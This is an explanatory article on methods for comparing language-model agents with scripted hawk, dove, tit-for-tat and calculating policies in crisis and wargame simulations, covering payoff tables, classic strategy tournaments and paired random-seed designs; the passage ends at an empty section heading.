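# Comparing language-model agents with scripted hawk, dove, tit-for-tat and calculating policies in crisis simulations

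## Language-model agents, crisis simulations and scripted policies

A crisis simulation is a game in which each player leads a state in a dispute and chooses each turn how far to escalate. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, had two rival versions of a "Cold War Game" in the 1950s, and by the 1980s its strategy simulator could include rule-following computer players alongside human ones, as Hogan and Brennen recount in *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024). Researchers now also use large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and Claude, as players. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, set three such models against each other in a simulated nuclear crisis, and in 95% of the games at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons.

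That number could come from the models, from the rules of the game, or partly from luck, since the tournament had only 21 games. One way to find out is to run the same game with much simpler players: one that always escalates, one that never does, one that copies its opponent, and one that calculates which move gives the best result. If they produce a similar number, the models' judgement is a poor explanation for it.

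As of late 2026, there seems to be no published crisis simulation that includes scripted hawk, dove, tit-for-tat and calculating policies alongside language models and exposes them all to the same random events. The evidence comes from separate studies of short repeated games, board games, crisis simulations with only language models as players, and the behavior of people and states.

### How a language model plays a crisis

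A language-model agent is a language model together with its prompt, its memory and any tools it can use. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) built about the simplest crisis game such an agent can play. Each period, a program sends each of two agents a text with the rules, the agent's identity, the period number and a record of that agent's earlier actions and reasoning. The model returns an action (attack or do nothing), a message and its private reasoning. The program then resolves both actions together and either starts the next period or ends the game. An attack by either agent ends the game, and 65% of the 80 baseline games ended that way.

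The engine is the part of the program that applies the rules. In most crisis simulations, including Chupilkin's, the engine resolves moves simultaneously, so each player has to guess what the other will do before committing to its own move. If the players took turns, the second could react to the first's move, and the game would lose much of the danger of a crisis.

Two moves are too few for most purposes, so larger simulations use an escalation ladder, a list of moves, called rungs, ordered from concession to all-out war. The idea goes back to the strategist Herman Kahn, whose 1965 ladder had 44 rungs. Payne's has 30, from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. The models receive a verbal description of each rung but not the number the engine assigns to it. Once both players have chosen, the engine compares their rungs, shifts territory towards the player on the higher one, weakens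 both armies and checks whether either player has won.

The scenario is the starting situation, with its stakes, roles and any deadline. The seed is a number that fixes the simulation's random events so that a researcher can repeat them in another run. Payne's engine, for instance, has a 5% to 15% chance of pushing a nuclear-level move one to three rungs higher than the player intended. A seed can fix when these accidents happen, but it does not by itself fix what the model writes, because language models usually have some randomness of their own.

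All this assumes a fixed list of moves, which some wargames don't have. Hogan and Brennen distinguish quantitative games, where players pick from set options and the rules determine the consequences, from qualitative ones, where players describe in their own words what they would do and a moderator decides what happens. A language model can play both kinds, but a simple hand-written rule can play only the quantitative kind, so the two can be compared only in games with an escalation ladder or a similar set of options.

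### Two payoff tables

Much of the theory and most experiments with simple players use games with only two moves. Two payoff tables cover nearly all of these games. In each cell, the row player's payoff comes first.

The Prisoner's Dilemma, with the numbers that the Axelrod documentation's *Background to Axelrod's Tournament* lists for the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod began in 1979:

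| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Prisoner's Dilemma* defines the game by the order of its payoffs; the exact numbers are a convention. The temptation payoff for defecting alone (5) is highest, followed by the reward for mutual cooperation (3), the punishment for mutual defection (1), and the "sucker" payoff for cooperating alone (0).

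The Hawk-Dove game, which political scientists usually call Chicken, has a prize worth V and a fight that costs C:

| | Opponent gives way (Dove) | Opponent fights (Hawk) |
|---|---|---|
| **Give way (Dove)** | V/2, V/2 | 0, V |
| **Fight (Hawk)** | V, 0 | (V − C)/2, (V − C)/2 |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* article explains the assumptions behind the payoffs. A Dove that meets a Hawk retreats at once and gets nothing, while the Hawk takes the whole prize, worth V. Two Doves share the prize equally. Two Hawks fight, and each is equally likely to be injured and lose C, so each gets (V − C)/2 on average. The game is Chicken only when C is greater than V. With V = 4 and C = 10, for example, two Hawks get −3 each, a Hawk facing a Dove gets 4, the Dove gets 0, and two Doves get 2 each.

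In both games, a player's best outcome is to escalate against an opponent who does not. The best response to an opponent who escalates is to defect as well in the Prisoner's Dilemma, since 1 is better than 0, but to give way in Chicken, since 0 is better than −3. Mutual escalation is the worst outcome for both players in Chicken and only the second worst in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If fighting does little enough damage, Chicken becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma, as it does with V = 4 and C = 2, when two Hawks get 1 each.

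A model that meets force with force may protect its score in the Prisoner's Dilemma but lower it in Chicken. The engine's scoring rules are worth checking because the story in the prompt can suggest the wrong game. Chupilkin gives the agents a ranking of outcomes without numbers, and the ranking matches the Prisoner's Dilemma. In Payne's simulation, the player on the higher rung of the escalation ladder gains territory in proportion to the gap, and mutual destruction ends the game only if both sides choose the top rung in the same turn. Going somewhat higher than the opponent is therefore an advantage over most of the ladder, even though the briefings' many references to annihilation suggest Chicken.

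### Four scripts, and what a persona prompt is

A scripted policy, or script, is a hand-written rule that fixes a player's move from the state and history of the game, with no language model involved. Four scripts recur throughout this subject:

- The hawk escalates whatever the opponent does.
- The dove never escalates.
- Tit-for-tat opens peacefully and then copies the opponent's last move.
- The calculating policy holds beliefs about the opponent, updates them as the game goes on, and picks the move with the highest expected payoff.

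In a game where players can only cooperate or defect, the hawk always defects and the dove always cooperates. Whether the scripts behave differently depends on the game. In Chupilkin's game, tit-for-tat would behave exactly like the dove, because it opens peacefully and the first attack ends the game before it can retaliate.

Researchers also create hawks and doves by telling a language model to act as one. These instructions, called persona prompts, are much looser than scripts. Hogan and Brennen wrote personas for the leaders of two invented countries that want the same province. The dove's goal was to "avoid war at all costs", while the hawk was to pursue the national aim even if that meant starting a war. In 20 runs of each pairing, armed conflict broke out once between two doves, 4 times between a dove and a hawk, and 14 times between two hawks.

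The personas clearly had an effect. Still, two hawks avoided armed conflict in 6 of their 20 games, which two hawk scripts could not do in any game where escalation means fighting. In this simulation, another language-model agent acts as moderator and combines both leaders' plans into a story. Hogan and Brennen recommend telling it to "include unexpected consequences", so the moderator may have started the one war between doves without either dove planning to fight.

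Small changes in how a persona is presented can also change how an agent plays. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) told OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to maximise its long-term payoff, look for exploitable patterns in the opponent and adjust its strategy, which is roughly the calculating policy in words. Two copies of the model then played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma against each other, over 30 seeds. They cooperated 98.2% of the time when the instruction was written in plain sentences, but only 23.0% of the time when nearly the same words were formatted as a bulleted list. It is hard to say which result represents the calculating version of GPT-5.2. A scripted calculating policy has no prompt layout to change, and anyone who has the code can predict its next move.

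### What "escalated in 80% of games" means

In a hypothetical case, a laboratory reports that its model escalated in 80% of games. Each game lasts ten turns and counts as escalated if the model's state goes above the conventional rungs at least once. Under the engine's accident rule, the state also has a 10% chance each turn of ending up above those rungs, whatever the player chose.

Now put a dove in the model's seat. The dove never chooses to escalate, but it gets through ten turns without an accident only with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. It therefore "escalates" in 65% of games. A hawk scores 100%. If accidents strike independently of the model's choices, the model's 80% implies that it would have escalated of its own accord in about 43% of games:

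(0.80 − 0.65) / (1.00 − 0.65) ≈ 0.43

Without the accident rule, the dove scores 0%, so the same 80% comes entirely from the model's choices. In a third case, there are again no accidents, but the opponent tends to collapse before even a hawk climbing one rung at a time can get above the conventional range. If that hawk scores 82%, a model that scores 80% is about as warlike as the hawk. The 80% alone is not enough to tell these cases apart.

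In Chupilkin's game, the effect of hawks and doves can be worked out without running the simulation. If either player is a hawk, 100% of games include an attack, and if both are doves, 0% do, so the observed 65% does reflect choices that the models made. But the 65% is a share of games, so a game counts even if only one of the two agents attacks. The same is true of Payne's 95%, which would include a game in which a dove faced a model that used a nuclear weapon. Finding out how a dove or a hawk would change the overall rate in Payne's game would require running the simulation, because the effect depends on how the other player responds and how soon someone wins.

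Win rates have the same weakness. In the strategy game used in *RuleSmith* (2026), a study of automatic game balancing, language-model agents won every game against an opponent that moved at random. They won between 54% and 78% of games against an agent that followed a few greedy rules, such as building cavalry whenever it had the resources. That range depended partly on the game's settings. The larger of the two models, playing the Nomads, beat the same rule-based agent 78% of the time under one set of parameters and 62% under another.

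### Opponent, substitute, yardstick

A script can do three different jobs in such a comparison.

When a script is the **opponent**, every model tested faces the same behaviour. Ye and colleagues had each model play against four scripts: tit-for-tat, always cooperate, always defect and choose at random. Changing from sentences to bullets shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27 percentage points against these scripts, compared with 75 points against a copy of itself. The shift was probably larger against a copy because the copy's behaviour changed too, and each side's reaction affected the other's next move. For DeepSeek's model, however, the shift against a copy was less than half as large as the shift against the scripts.

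*Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), the second version of a set of test games for groups of artificial agents, puts the agents under test in some seats, called "focal" seats, and fills the rest with bots that those agents did not meet in training. It then averages the score over the tested agents alone. A crisis simulation can use the same convention with one focal seat. The researcher changes the occupant of that seat from run to run and leaves everyone else in place.

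As a **substitute**, the script takes over the focal seat, as the dove and the hawk did in the invented case. The scenario, seed and opponents stay the same, so the difference in outcome is the effect of swapping the player. That effect includes the opponents' reactions. If a model in the other seat turns aggressive because the dove looks weak, the resulting war counts in the dove's score, even though the dove did nothing to start it.

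Some studies replace all the scripted players with language models at once. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) studied a game in which players build industry and armies, attack their neighbours and draw on a shared biosphere. They ran it with rule-based players, which have fixed preferences about production and attack, and separately with language models, and used the rule-based runs to help interpret the models' behaviour. This kind of comparison can show that a group of models behaves differently from a group of scripted players, but not how much any one player contributes to the difference.

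When a script is used as a **yardstick**, the model plays the game and the researcher works out what the script would have done at each turn, given the same history. Suppose that over four turns the opponent holds back, escalates, holds back and holds back again, while the model escalates only on the third turn. Tit-for-tat would have made the same four moves as the model. The dove agrees with the model on three of them and the hawk on one. Four turns are too few to show much, and the method depends heavily on the opponent. If the opponent had never escalated, tit-for-tat and the dove would have made the same moves throughout, and counting matches could not have shown which of the two the model was following.

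## The four scripted policies and what theory predicts for them

A script can replace a player, or serve as a benchmark for one, only if it specifies a move for every situation the game can reach. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) defines a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma as a map from the two players' past moves to a probability for each possible next move. The hawk and the dove ignore this history. Tit-for-tat uses only the opponent's last move, and the calculating policy may use the whole history.

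*Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (Knight, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) prints the full tit-for-tat program from that tournament. Its key line sets the player's move equal to the opponent's previous one. The program opens peacefully only because the tournament code supplied "cooperate" as the move before round one.

### From two moves to eleven

On a ladder where rung 0 is the most conciliatory move and rung 10 is all-out war, the four rules could look like this:

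| Script | Two moves | Rungs 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | Defect every turn | Open at rung 1, then go one rung higher each turn until rung 10 |
| Dove | Cooperate every turn | Stay at rung 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | Cooperate first, then repeat the opponent's last move | Open at rung 0, then go to the opponent's last rung |
| Calculating policy | Update beliefs, then play the move with the highest expected payoff | The same, with eleven moves to compare |

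The right-hand column reflects several decisions that don't arise in the two-move game. A hawk could instead jump straight to rung 10, which in some engines would end the game on the first turn. A dove could stand firm without escalating by holding the scenario's starting rung, whereas a dove on rung 0 keeps conceding. In an engine like Payne's, which gives territory to the player on the higher rung, the conceding dove loses territory to almost any opponent.

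Tit-for-tat is the most awkward of the four policies to translate to an escalation ladder. The version in the table copies the opponent's level, but another version copies the opponent's change, going up two rungs when the opponent does. If both versions start on rung 0 and the opponent stays on rung 4 throughout, the first moves to rung 4 and looks belligerent, while the second stays on rung 0 and looks passive. The script also needs a rule for when it can't copy a move, for example because its state has no nuclear weapons.

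Tit-for-tat also lags because it copies its opponent's previous move. Against the climbing hawk, which plays rungs 1, 2, 3 and so on, it plays 0, 1, 2 and stays one rung behind until both reach the top. In the two-move game, tit-for-tat does badly in only one round because of this delay, but in an engine that rewards the higher rung, it loses some territory on each of the first ten turns.

### What the calculating policy has to assume

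The calculating policy needs a list of opponent types and a starting belief, or prior, in each. Every type is itself a rule that gives a probability for each move. After the opponent moves, the policy updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule:

new belief in a type = (old belief in that type × probability that the type makes this move) / (the same product summed over all types)

Suppose the opponent is a hawk, a dove or a tit-for-tat player, each with a prior probability of 1/3. Only a hawk defects in the first round, so if the opponent defects, the probability that it is a hawk rises to 1. If the opponent cooperates, that probability falls to 0 and the other two types have a probability of 1/2 each.

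To choose a move, the policy compares plans. A plan covers all the remaining turns and can react to what the opponent does along the way. Its expected payoff is

expected payoff of a plan = sum over all types of (belief in the type × total payoff of the plan against that type)

The policy makes the first move of the best plan, sees the opponent's reply, updates and repeats.

These formulas don't determine the prior or the list of types, and the update fails if no listed type fits the opponent's moves. For example, an opponent that cooperates for two rounds with a cooperating player and then defects is not a hawk, a dove or tit-for-tat, so every product in the update is zero and the formula divides zero by zero. One remedy is to give each type a small chance of breaking its own rule. If that chance is 5%, a defection in the first round raises the belief in hawk to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.05 + 0.05),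 or about 90%, and later moves can still lower it.

The author must also assign a numerical utility to every outcome. A ranking is not enough, because the policy has to weigh a likely small gain against an unlikely disaster. Chupilkin's game gives the players only a ranking, so anyone who adds a calculating policy to it has to invent the numbers. In a nuclear simulation, these numbers determine how many lost provinces are as bad as one destroyed city, and two authors could reasonably disagree about that by a factor of a thousand.

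Finally, the calculating policy needs a horizon, the number of turns it looks ahead. If it looks only at the current round of a Prisoner's Dilemma, defection gives the higher payoff whatever the opponent does, so the policy acts as a hawk. A long horizon can take a lot of computation, since ten turns on an eleven-rung ladder allow 11¹⁰, or about 26 billion, sequences of a player's own moves.

### A round robin by hand

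The Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 is small enough to work out completely. Let each match last ten rounds, let the calculating policy have the length of the match and the equal priors above, and let it cooperate whenever two moves are equally good. Each row gives the points that the script on the left scores against each opponent:

| | Hawk | Dove | Tit-for-tat | Calculating | Total | Total without self-play |
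|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Calculating** | 10 | 48 | 31 | 10 | 99 | 89 |
| **Tit-for-tat** | 9 | 30 | 30 | 26 | 95 | 65 |
| **Hawk** | 10 | 50 | 14 | 10 | 84 | 74 |
| **Dove** | 0 | 30 | 30 | 3 | 63 | 33 |

The calculating policy opens with defection to test whether a peaceful opponent will retaliate, since a dove and tit-for-tat behave identically until someone defects against them. If the opponent is tit-for-tat, the policy scores 5 and then 0 as it returns to cooperation, one point less than the 6 it would have scored by cooperating in both rounds. If the opponent is a dove, the policy can keep defecting without retaliation and gain two extra points in every round, so it gains more the earlier it finds a dove.

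Defecting at once earns 10 points against a hawk, 48 against a dove and 31 against tit-for-tat, an average of 29.7. Cooperating first and testing in round two earns 9, 46 and 31 against the same three policies, an average of 28.7. Cooperating until the last round and then defecting earns 9, 32 and 32, an average of 24.3.

In round two, after a cooperative reply, cooperation and defection are exactly tied for the calculating policy. Cooperating leads to 43 further points against a dove and 26 against tit-for-tat, while defecting leads to 45 and 24. Under the tie rule, the policy cooperates. If it defected instead, it would still total 99, but tit-for-tat's total would drop from 95 to 93 and the dove's from 63 to 60.

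Two calculating policies do badly together because their list of possible opponent types doesn't include another calculating policy. Both defect in round one, and only hawks on the list open that way, so each policy assigns probability 1 to the other being a hawk. The best reply to a hawk is to defect, which gives the other policy more evidence that it is facing a hawk. Each step of this reasoning is sound given the list, but the two policies score only 10 points each, while two tit-for-tat players score 30 each.

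Adjusting the prior helps only if the adjustment is large. With equal weight on hawk and dove, the prior on tit-for-tat has to reach 17/19, about 89%, before cooperation is as good an opening as defection. Removing the dove from the list works better. With equal priors on hawk and tit-for-tat, both openings have the same expected payoff, and the tie rule selects cooperation. Two such policies cooperate for nine rounds, defect in the last and score 28 each. The calculating policy's total rises to 101, even though it now fails to exploit the dove. Without self-play, however, the change makes the hawk the winner of this tournament, with 78 points to the calculating policy's 73.

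The defection in round ten happens because the match has a known end. *The Evolution of Cooperation* (Axelrod, 1984) extends this reasoning to the whole match. Both players defect on the last move because they have no future cooperation to protect. Each can foresee this on the move before, so neither has a reason to cooperate then either, and cooperation unravels back to the first move. The calculating policy avoids this only because it treats its opponents as fixed scripts rather than as players who also calculate.

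Tit-for-tat has better theoretical support when the end of the match is uncertain. According to *On Six Advances in Cooperation Theory* (Axelrod, 2000), a player facing tit-for-tat can do no better than play tit-for-tat when w is greater than both (T − R)/(T − P) and (T − R)/(R − S). Here T, R, P and S are the temptation, reward, punishment and sucker payoffs, and w is the weight of each round relative to the one before, which can be the chance that the match continues. With the usual payoffs, the two thresholds are 1/2 and 2/3, so the match must have more than a two-thirds chance of continuing after each round. A crisis with a fixed deadline doesn't meet this condition, nor does one likely to end in two turns.

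### Hawks and doves in Chicken

All these totals are for the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the Hawk-Dove game with V = 4 and C = 10, two hawks get −3 each per round, and the ranking of the simple scripts reverses. If the calculating policy is left out and each script plays ten rounds against itself and each of the other two, the hawk, tit-for-tat and the dove score 74, 69 and 60 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but −13, 13 and 40 in Hawk-Dove. Tit-for-tat scores less than the dove in Hawk-Dove because it fights the hawk for nine rounds and ends that match on −27, while the dove gives way every time and ends on 0.

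The dove's success would not last if players could switch to whatever was paying best. Suppose players meet at random for a single round, and a share p of them are hawks. A hawk meets another hawk with probability p and a dove otherwise, so the average payoffs are:

- hawk: −3p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − 7p
- dove: 0p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − 2p

The two average payoffs are equal when 4 − 7p = 2 − 2p, which gives p = 0.4. Below that, hawks do better than doves and their share grows. At p = 0.2, for instance, hawks average 2.6 and doves 1.6. At p = 0.6, hawks average −0.2 and doves 0.8, so the hawk share shrinks. The same algebra with V and C gives a stable hawk share of V/C whenever the cost of a fight, C, exceeds the value of the prize, V. If C is less than V, hawks always do better and take over.

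At the stable point everyone averages 1.2, although a population of doves would average 2. The 40% is therefore a prediction about where a population settles, not a recommendation. It also doesn't mean that a language model in a crisis simulation should escalate 40% of the time, since a simulation usually has two players, many turns and no evolving population.

The calculation gives a one-round calculating policy its rule if p is read as the policy's belief that this particular opponent will fight. The policy should fight when p is below V/C and give way when p is above it, so at p = 0.45 it gives way. The Bayesian script in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) plays the best response to the single most likely type of opponent. A policy designed that way would treat this opponent as a dove and fight. Both policies update their beliefs, but here they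 make opposite moves on the same evidence.

### One accident between two copiers

Two tit-for-tat players cooperate forever if nothing goes wrong. Now suppose that in round 3 player A means to cooperate but an accident turns the move into a defection:

| Round | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | Cooperate | **Defect (accident)** | Cooperate | Defect | Cooperate |
| **B** | Cooperate | Cooperate | Defect | Cooperate | Defect |

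If A defects by accident in round 3 of a match between two tit-for-tat players, B retaliates in round 4, A retaliates in round 5, and they keep taking turns defecting. Each player now averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3. Brembs (1996) notes in *Chaos, cheating and cooperation* that the reprisals last until the next error. That error may restore peace, but it is just as likely to make both players keep defecting. In a very long match with occasional accidents, the pair spends a quarter of its time in peace, half in alternating reprisals and a quarter in mutual defection. Each player then averages 2.25 points a round, the same as if both chose their moves by tossing a coin.

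The echo can be worse on a ladder. If an accident raises A's move from rung 0 to rung 3, the players copy the 3 back and forth in the same way. Another accident can raise it to 5, and exact copying never lowers it. If an engine's accidents only push moves upwards, as Payne's do with nuclear-level moves, they can only drive two level-copiers up the ladder. Someone who saw only the final rungs might mistake the copiers for hawks.

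Generous tit-for-tat avoids this by still cooperating with probability q after the opponent defects. Brembs reports that q should be the smaller of 1 − (T − R)/(R − S) and (R − P)/(T − P). With the usual payoffs, these are 1/3 and 1/2, so q is 1/3.

Both terms guard against exploitation. An opponent that defects once gains 2 points, then loses 3 if the generous player retaliates when it returns to cooperation. The expected loss is at least as large as the gain if q is no more than 1/3. An opponent that always defects averages 1 + 4q points a round, which is no more than the 3 points for cooperation if q is no more than 1/2. At q = 1/3, an accidental defection causes two reprisals on average, and the chance that the reprisals are still going after five rounds is about 13%. However, a hawk exploits the generous player's cooperation in a third of all rounds.

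Pavlov, another script that Brembs discusses, repeats its move after a payoff of 5 or 3 and changes it after a 1 or a 0. If two Pavlov players are cooperating and A defects by accident, A gets 5 and defects again, while B gets 0 and switches to defection. Both then get 1 and switch back to cooperation, two rounds after the accident. Against a hawk, however, Pavlov alternates between defecting and cooperating, which gives the hawk a payoff of 5 every other round.

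### Contests between scripts

Biologists were simulating contests of this kind before Axelrod's tournaments. In *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, Maynard Smith and Price (1973) asked why animals with dangerous weapons seldom use them on their own species. Snakes, for example, wrestle without biting. In their model, two animals take turns choosing whether to fight conventionally, fight dangerously or retreat. A dangerous move has a 10% chance of seriously injuring the opponent, which then has to retreat. An animal gains 60 points for winning, loses 100 for a serious injury and 2 for each scratch, and gains up to 20 for a short contest if it is uninjured.

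They wrote five scripts:

- The hawk always fights dangerously until it is injured or the opponent retreats.
- The mouse fights conventionally and retreats at the first dangerous move.
- The bully attacks dangerously but backs off when the opponent hits back, and retreats if it does so twice.
- The retaliator fights conventionally and answers a dangerous move with another.
- The prober-retaliator does much the same, but makes an unprovoked dangerous move 5% of the time and keeps going if the opponent fails to retaliate.

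The mouse is close to the dove of Maynard Smith's later book, which, as the London Review of Books' *Evolution and Theory of Games* describes it, fights only in ritual form. The retaliator is a relative of tit-for-tat. Maynard Smith and Price simulated 2,000 contests for each pairing and reported the average payoff to the script in each row:

| | Hawk | Retaliator | Mouse | Prober-retaliator | Bully |
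|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | −19.5 | −18.1 | 80.0 | −18.9 | 74.6 |
| **Retaliator** | −22.3 | 29.0 | 29.0 | 23.1 | 57.1 |
| **Mouse** | 19.5 | 29.0 | 29.0 | 17.2 | 19.5 |
| **Prober-retaliator** | −20.1 | 26.9 | 56.7 | 21.9 | 59.4 |
| **Bully** | 4.9 | 11.9 | 80.0 | 11.2 | 41.5 |

Each column of the payoff table shows whether a script is stable once nearly everyone uses it. Among hawks, a mouse gets 19.5 and a hawk gets −19.5, so a population of hawks cannot last. Among retaliators, no script does better than the retaliator, but a mouse does equally well, so mice can multiply in a peaceful population. Once mice make up more than 7% of the population, the prober-retaliator starts to benefit from testing for them.

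In a plain round robin, by contrast, the bully has the highest row average at 29.9, ahead of the prober-retaliator at 29.0 and the retaliator at 23.2. The bully scores well against mice and other bullies, which would become rare if the population evolved, so which script is best depends on whether these weak players stay in the game.

The result also depends on the chance of injury and the penalty for retreating. Maynard Smith and Price note that the hawk becomes stable if the chance of injury from one dangerous move rises from 10% to 90%, because striking first then usually decides the contest. The hawk also wins if retreating uninjured carries the same penalty as being injured. The designer of a nuclear scenario can create similar conditions by making a first strike decisive or by describing backing down as the end of the state. Either choice could be enough on its own to make the hawk's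 behaviour sensible, regardless of which language models take part.

In Axelrod's tournaments, programs submitted by other people played the Prisoner's Dilemma. The first tournament had 14 entries and a program that moved at random, with 200 rounds per match. Tit-for-tat won with an average of 504 points per match, while constant mutual cooperation would have earned 600. Axelrod published the results and invited new entries. He received 62, many from computer hobbyists, and tit-for-tat won again, this time in matches whose length the players could not predict.

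Tit-for-tat won both tournaments even though it cannot outscore any opponent in a match. It never defects first, so it can at best tie. Rapoport, Seale and Colman re-ranked the first tournament by the number of opponents each program outscored in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (2015), and tit-for-tat came last. They also tried a two-stage format, in which the winners of three groups of five met in a final. Across all 756,756 possible group assignments, tit-for-tat won 11% of the time and an entry by Tideman and Chieruzzi won 30%.

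Tit-for-tat won on total points partly because of which other policies were entered. Eight of the entries never defected first, and two of the others largely decided the order among those eight. One of the two was Downing, a calculating policy that estimated how its opponent responded to its moves and chose accordingly. The eight entries' scores against Downing ranged from 158 to 601, and tit-for-tat scored 597. Downing finished tenth of the fifteen.

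Luck also played a part in the second tournament. Knight and colleagues got the original programs working again and ran the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won about 63% of the runs, and a program by Otto Borufsen, which had originally come third, won about 31%. Axelrod's published result came from a single run. Knight and colleagues also found a bug in the program that had originally come second. The corrected program came twelfth, though nobody can tell whether the bug affected the 1980 result.

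The results depended more on which programs entered than on the random seed. Most of the original entrants were cooperative, with cooperation in 75% of all moves, which helped tit-for-tat. It usually still won when up to four newer scripts from a modern library were added, with a share of wins between 61% and 85%. When Knight and colleagues entered the whole library, for a total of 272 entrants, the best of the original programs was Borufsen's, in sixteenth place. Most of the programs above it were produced by automated training. When each move had a 1% chance of being flipped, tit-for-tat lost first place even among the original entrants, and cooperation fell to 65%. Borufsen's program, which has a mechanism for escaping alternating defections, came tenth in this noisy version, ahead of tit-for-tat.

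Grim trigger cooperates until the opponent's first defection and then defects forever. According to Axelrod's 2000 essay, it finished 7th of 14 entries in the first tournament and 52nd of 62 in the second, the worst of the 39 scripts that never defected first. In the first tournament, it scored 207 against Downing, while the more forgiving tit-for-tat scored 597.

Wolfram (2026), in *Games between Programs*, played all possible small programs of a given kind against each other instead of having people pick the strategies. The main part of the study uses finite-state machines, which are programs that switch between a few internal states according to simple rules. According to an unsigned summary, also titled *Games Between Programs* (2026), grim trigger came first in the Prisoner's Dilemma and tit-for-tat ranked far lower.

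Wolfram's result shows that Axelrod's ranking does not hold against every set of opponents, but a complete list of tiny programs is hardly a neutral set either. Few people would submit most of these programs to a tournament, and a crisis simulation is unlikely to contain many opponents like them. Axelrod had already remarked in 2000, about an earlier simulation, that grim trigger is good at exploiting two-state machines because some of them keep trying to cooperate however often they are punished. This may also explain much of Wolfram's result.

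None of the four scripts is a neutral standard of good play. In Chicken against a hawk, for example, a dove outscores tit-for-tat. If a language model outscores tit-for-tat in a crisis simulation, the result is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the payoffs, the accident rate and the other players.

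## Matching scenarios and seeds so that only the player differs

Putting a script in the model's seat isolates the model's contribution only if everything else about the game stays the same.

### Setting up the match

To compare a language model with a dove in a two-player crisis, the researcher takes these steps:

1. Choose a scenario and fix everything in it that affects play, including the starting forces, stakes, roles, deadline and scoring rules.
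2. Choose a seed for the engine.
3. Pick the focal seat and put an opponent in the other seat. The opponent's model version, prompt, memory and settings stay the same throughout.
4. Give every occupant of the focal seat the same legal moves and the same information.
5. Play the game once with the model in the focal seat and once with the dove.
6. Swap the seats and play both games again.
7. Subtract the dove's result from the model's within each matched pair, and average the differences over many seeds and scenarios.

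The hawk, tit-for-tat and the calculating policy each add one more game per seed and seat.

It is hard to give scripts and models the same information. For example, a script that reads the rung numbers in Payne's engine has more information than the models, which receive only descriptions. A script also has nothing to write when players can message each other, as in Chupilkin's game, and its opponent may react to the silence. The researcher can switch messages off for everyone or give the script a few stock messages, which then become part of its policy.

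*A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogames* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids much of this in DECE, a benchmark built from ten strategy board games. DECE has no messages, and its engine sends each player only the information they are allowed to see and a list of legal moves. When players choose simultaneously, the engine holds their choices until everyone has submitted one.

If the model and the dove play each other, one may have the stronger army, and swapping seats removes that advantage. If they take turns in the same seat against a common opponent, they already have the same army, but repeating the games from the other seat tests whether the result holds for both states. A model might escalate 12 points more than the dove when it leads the stronger state and 2 points more when it leads the weaker one. The average of 7 describes neither case, so it makes sense to report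 both differences.

### Why pairing makes the estimate more precise

Simulation researchers call the reuse of random events common random numbers. Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues (2024), in *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers*, trace it to the Monte Carlo simulations of the 1950s. The idea seems fair because both systems face the same conditions, but Glasserman and Yao (1992), in *Some Guidelines and Guarantees for Common Random Numbers*, define it more precisely as a way of making two results depend on each other so that their difference varies less. For two results X and Y:

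Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2 Cov(X, Y)

If the two players face separate random events, the covariance between their results is zero. If they face the same events, and those events tend to push both results up or down together, the covariance is positive and the difference between the results is less noisy.

Suppose the engine scores each game from 0 to 100 for how far the focal state escalated. Over many games, the model's scores and the script's scores each have a standard deviation of 20, and the correlation within matched pairs is 0.6. The covariance is then 0.6 × 20 × 20 = 240. With 30 games per player, the standard error of the average difference is:

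- paired: √((400 + 400 − 480) / 30) ≈ 3.3
- unpaired: √((400 + 400) / 30) ≈ 5.2

An unpaired study would need 75 games per player to reach a standard error of 3.3. When both players' scores vary equally, pairing reduces the number of games needed by a fraction equal to the correlation between their scores, here 60%.

The 0.6 is invented, but *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) offers a rough guide from a different setting. It compares pairs of language models on the same test questions and finds that, on many tests, the difference between two models' scores varies about as much as one model's score, which implies a correlation of about 0.5. The correlation in a crisis simulation could be much lower, because a language model may resemble a scripted dove less than it resembles another language model.

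The correlation could even be negative. Wright and Ramsay (1979), in *On the Effectiveness of Common Random Numbers*, simulated a typical inventory system in which sharing random numbers made the results move in opposite directions and increased the variance. In a crisis, an event that makes fighting more destructive might cause a hawk to lose territory and help a dove keep some. With a correlation of −0.3, the paired standard error in the example rises to 5.9, worse than without pairing. The average difference is still correct, only less precise. Glasserman and Yao show that the method works best when both systems respond to the random inputs in the same direction, and they advise checking what happens when events change order. A researcher can also calculate the correlation from the first few dozen pairs.

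Besides improving precision, pairing can help show how often the model escalated by choice. In the earlier hypothetical case, where the dove scored 65% and the model 80%, the correction for accidents assumed that they occurred independently of the model's choices. With 100 matched seeds and the same accidents in both games, the researcher can look at the 35 seeds in which the dove had no accident. If the model escalated in 15 of them, it escalated by choice in 43% of the accident-free games. The standard error of the 15-point difference is 3.6 points with matched seeds and 6.2 without.

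### What a seed leaves open

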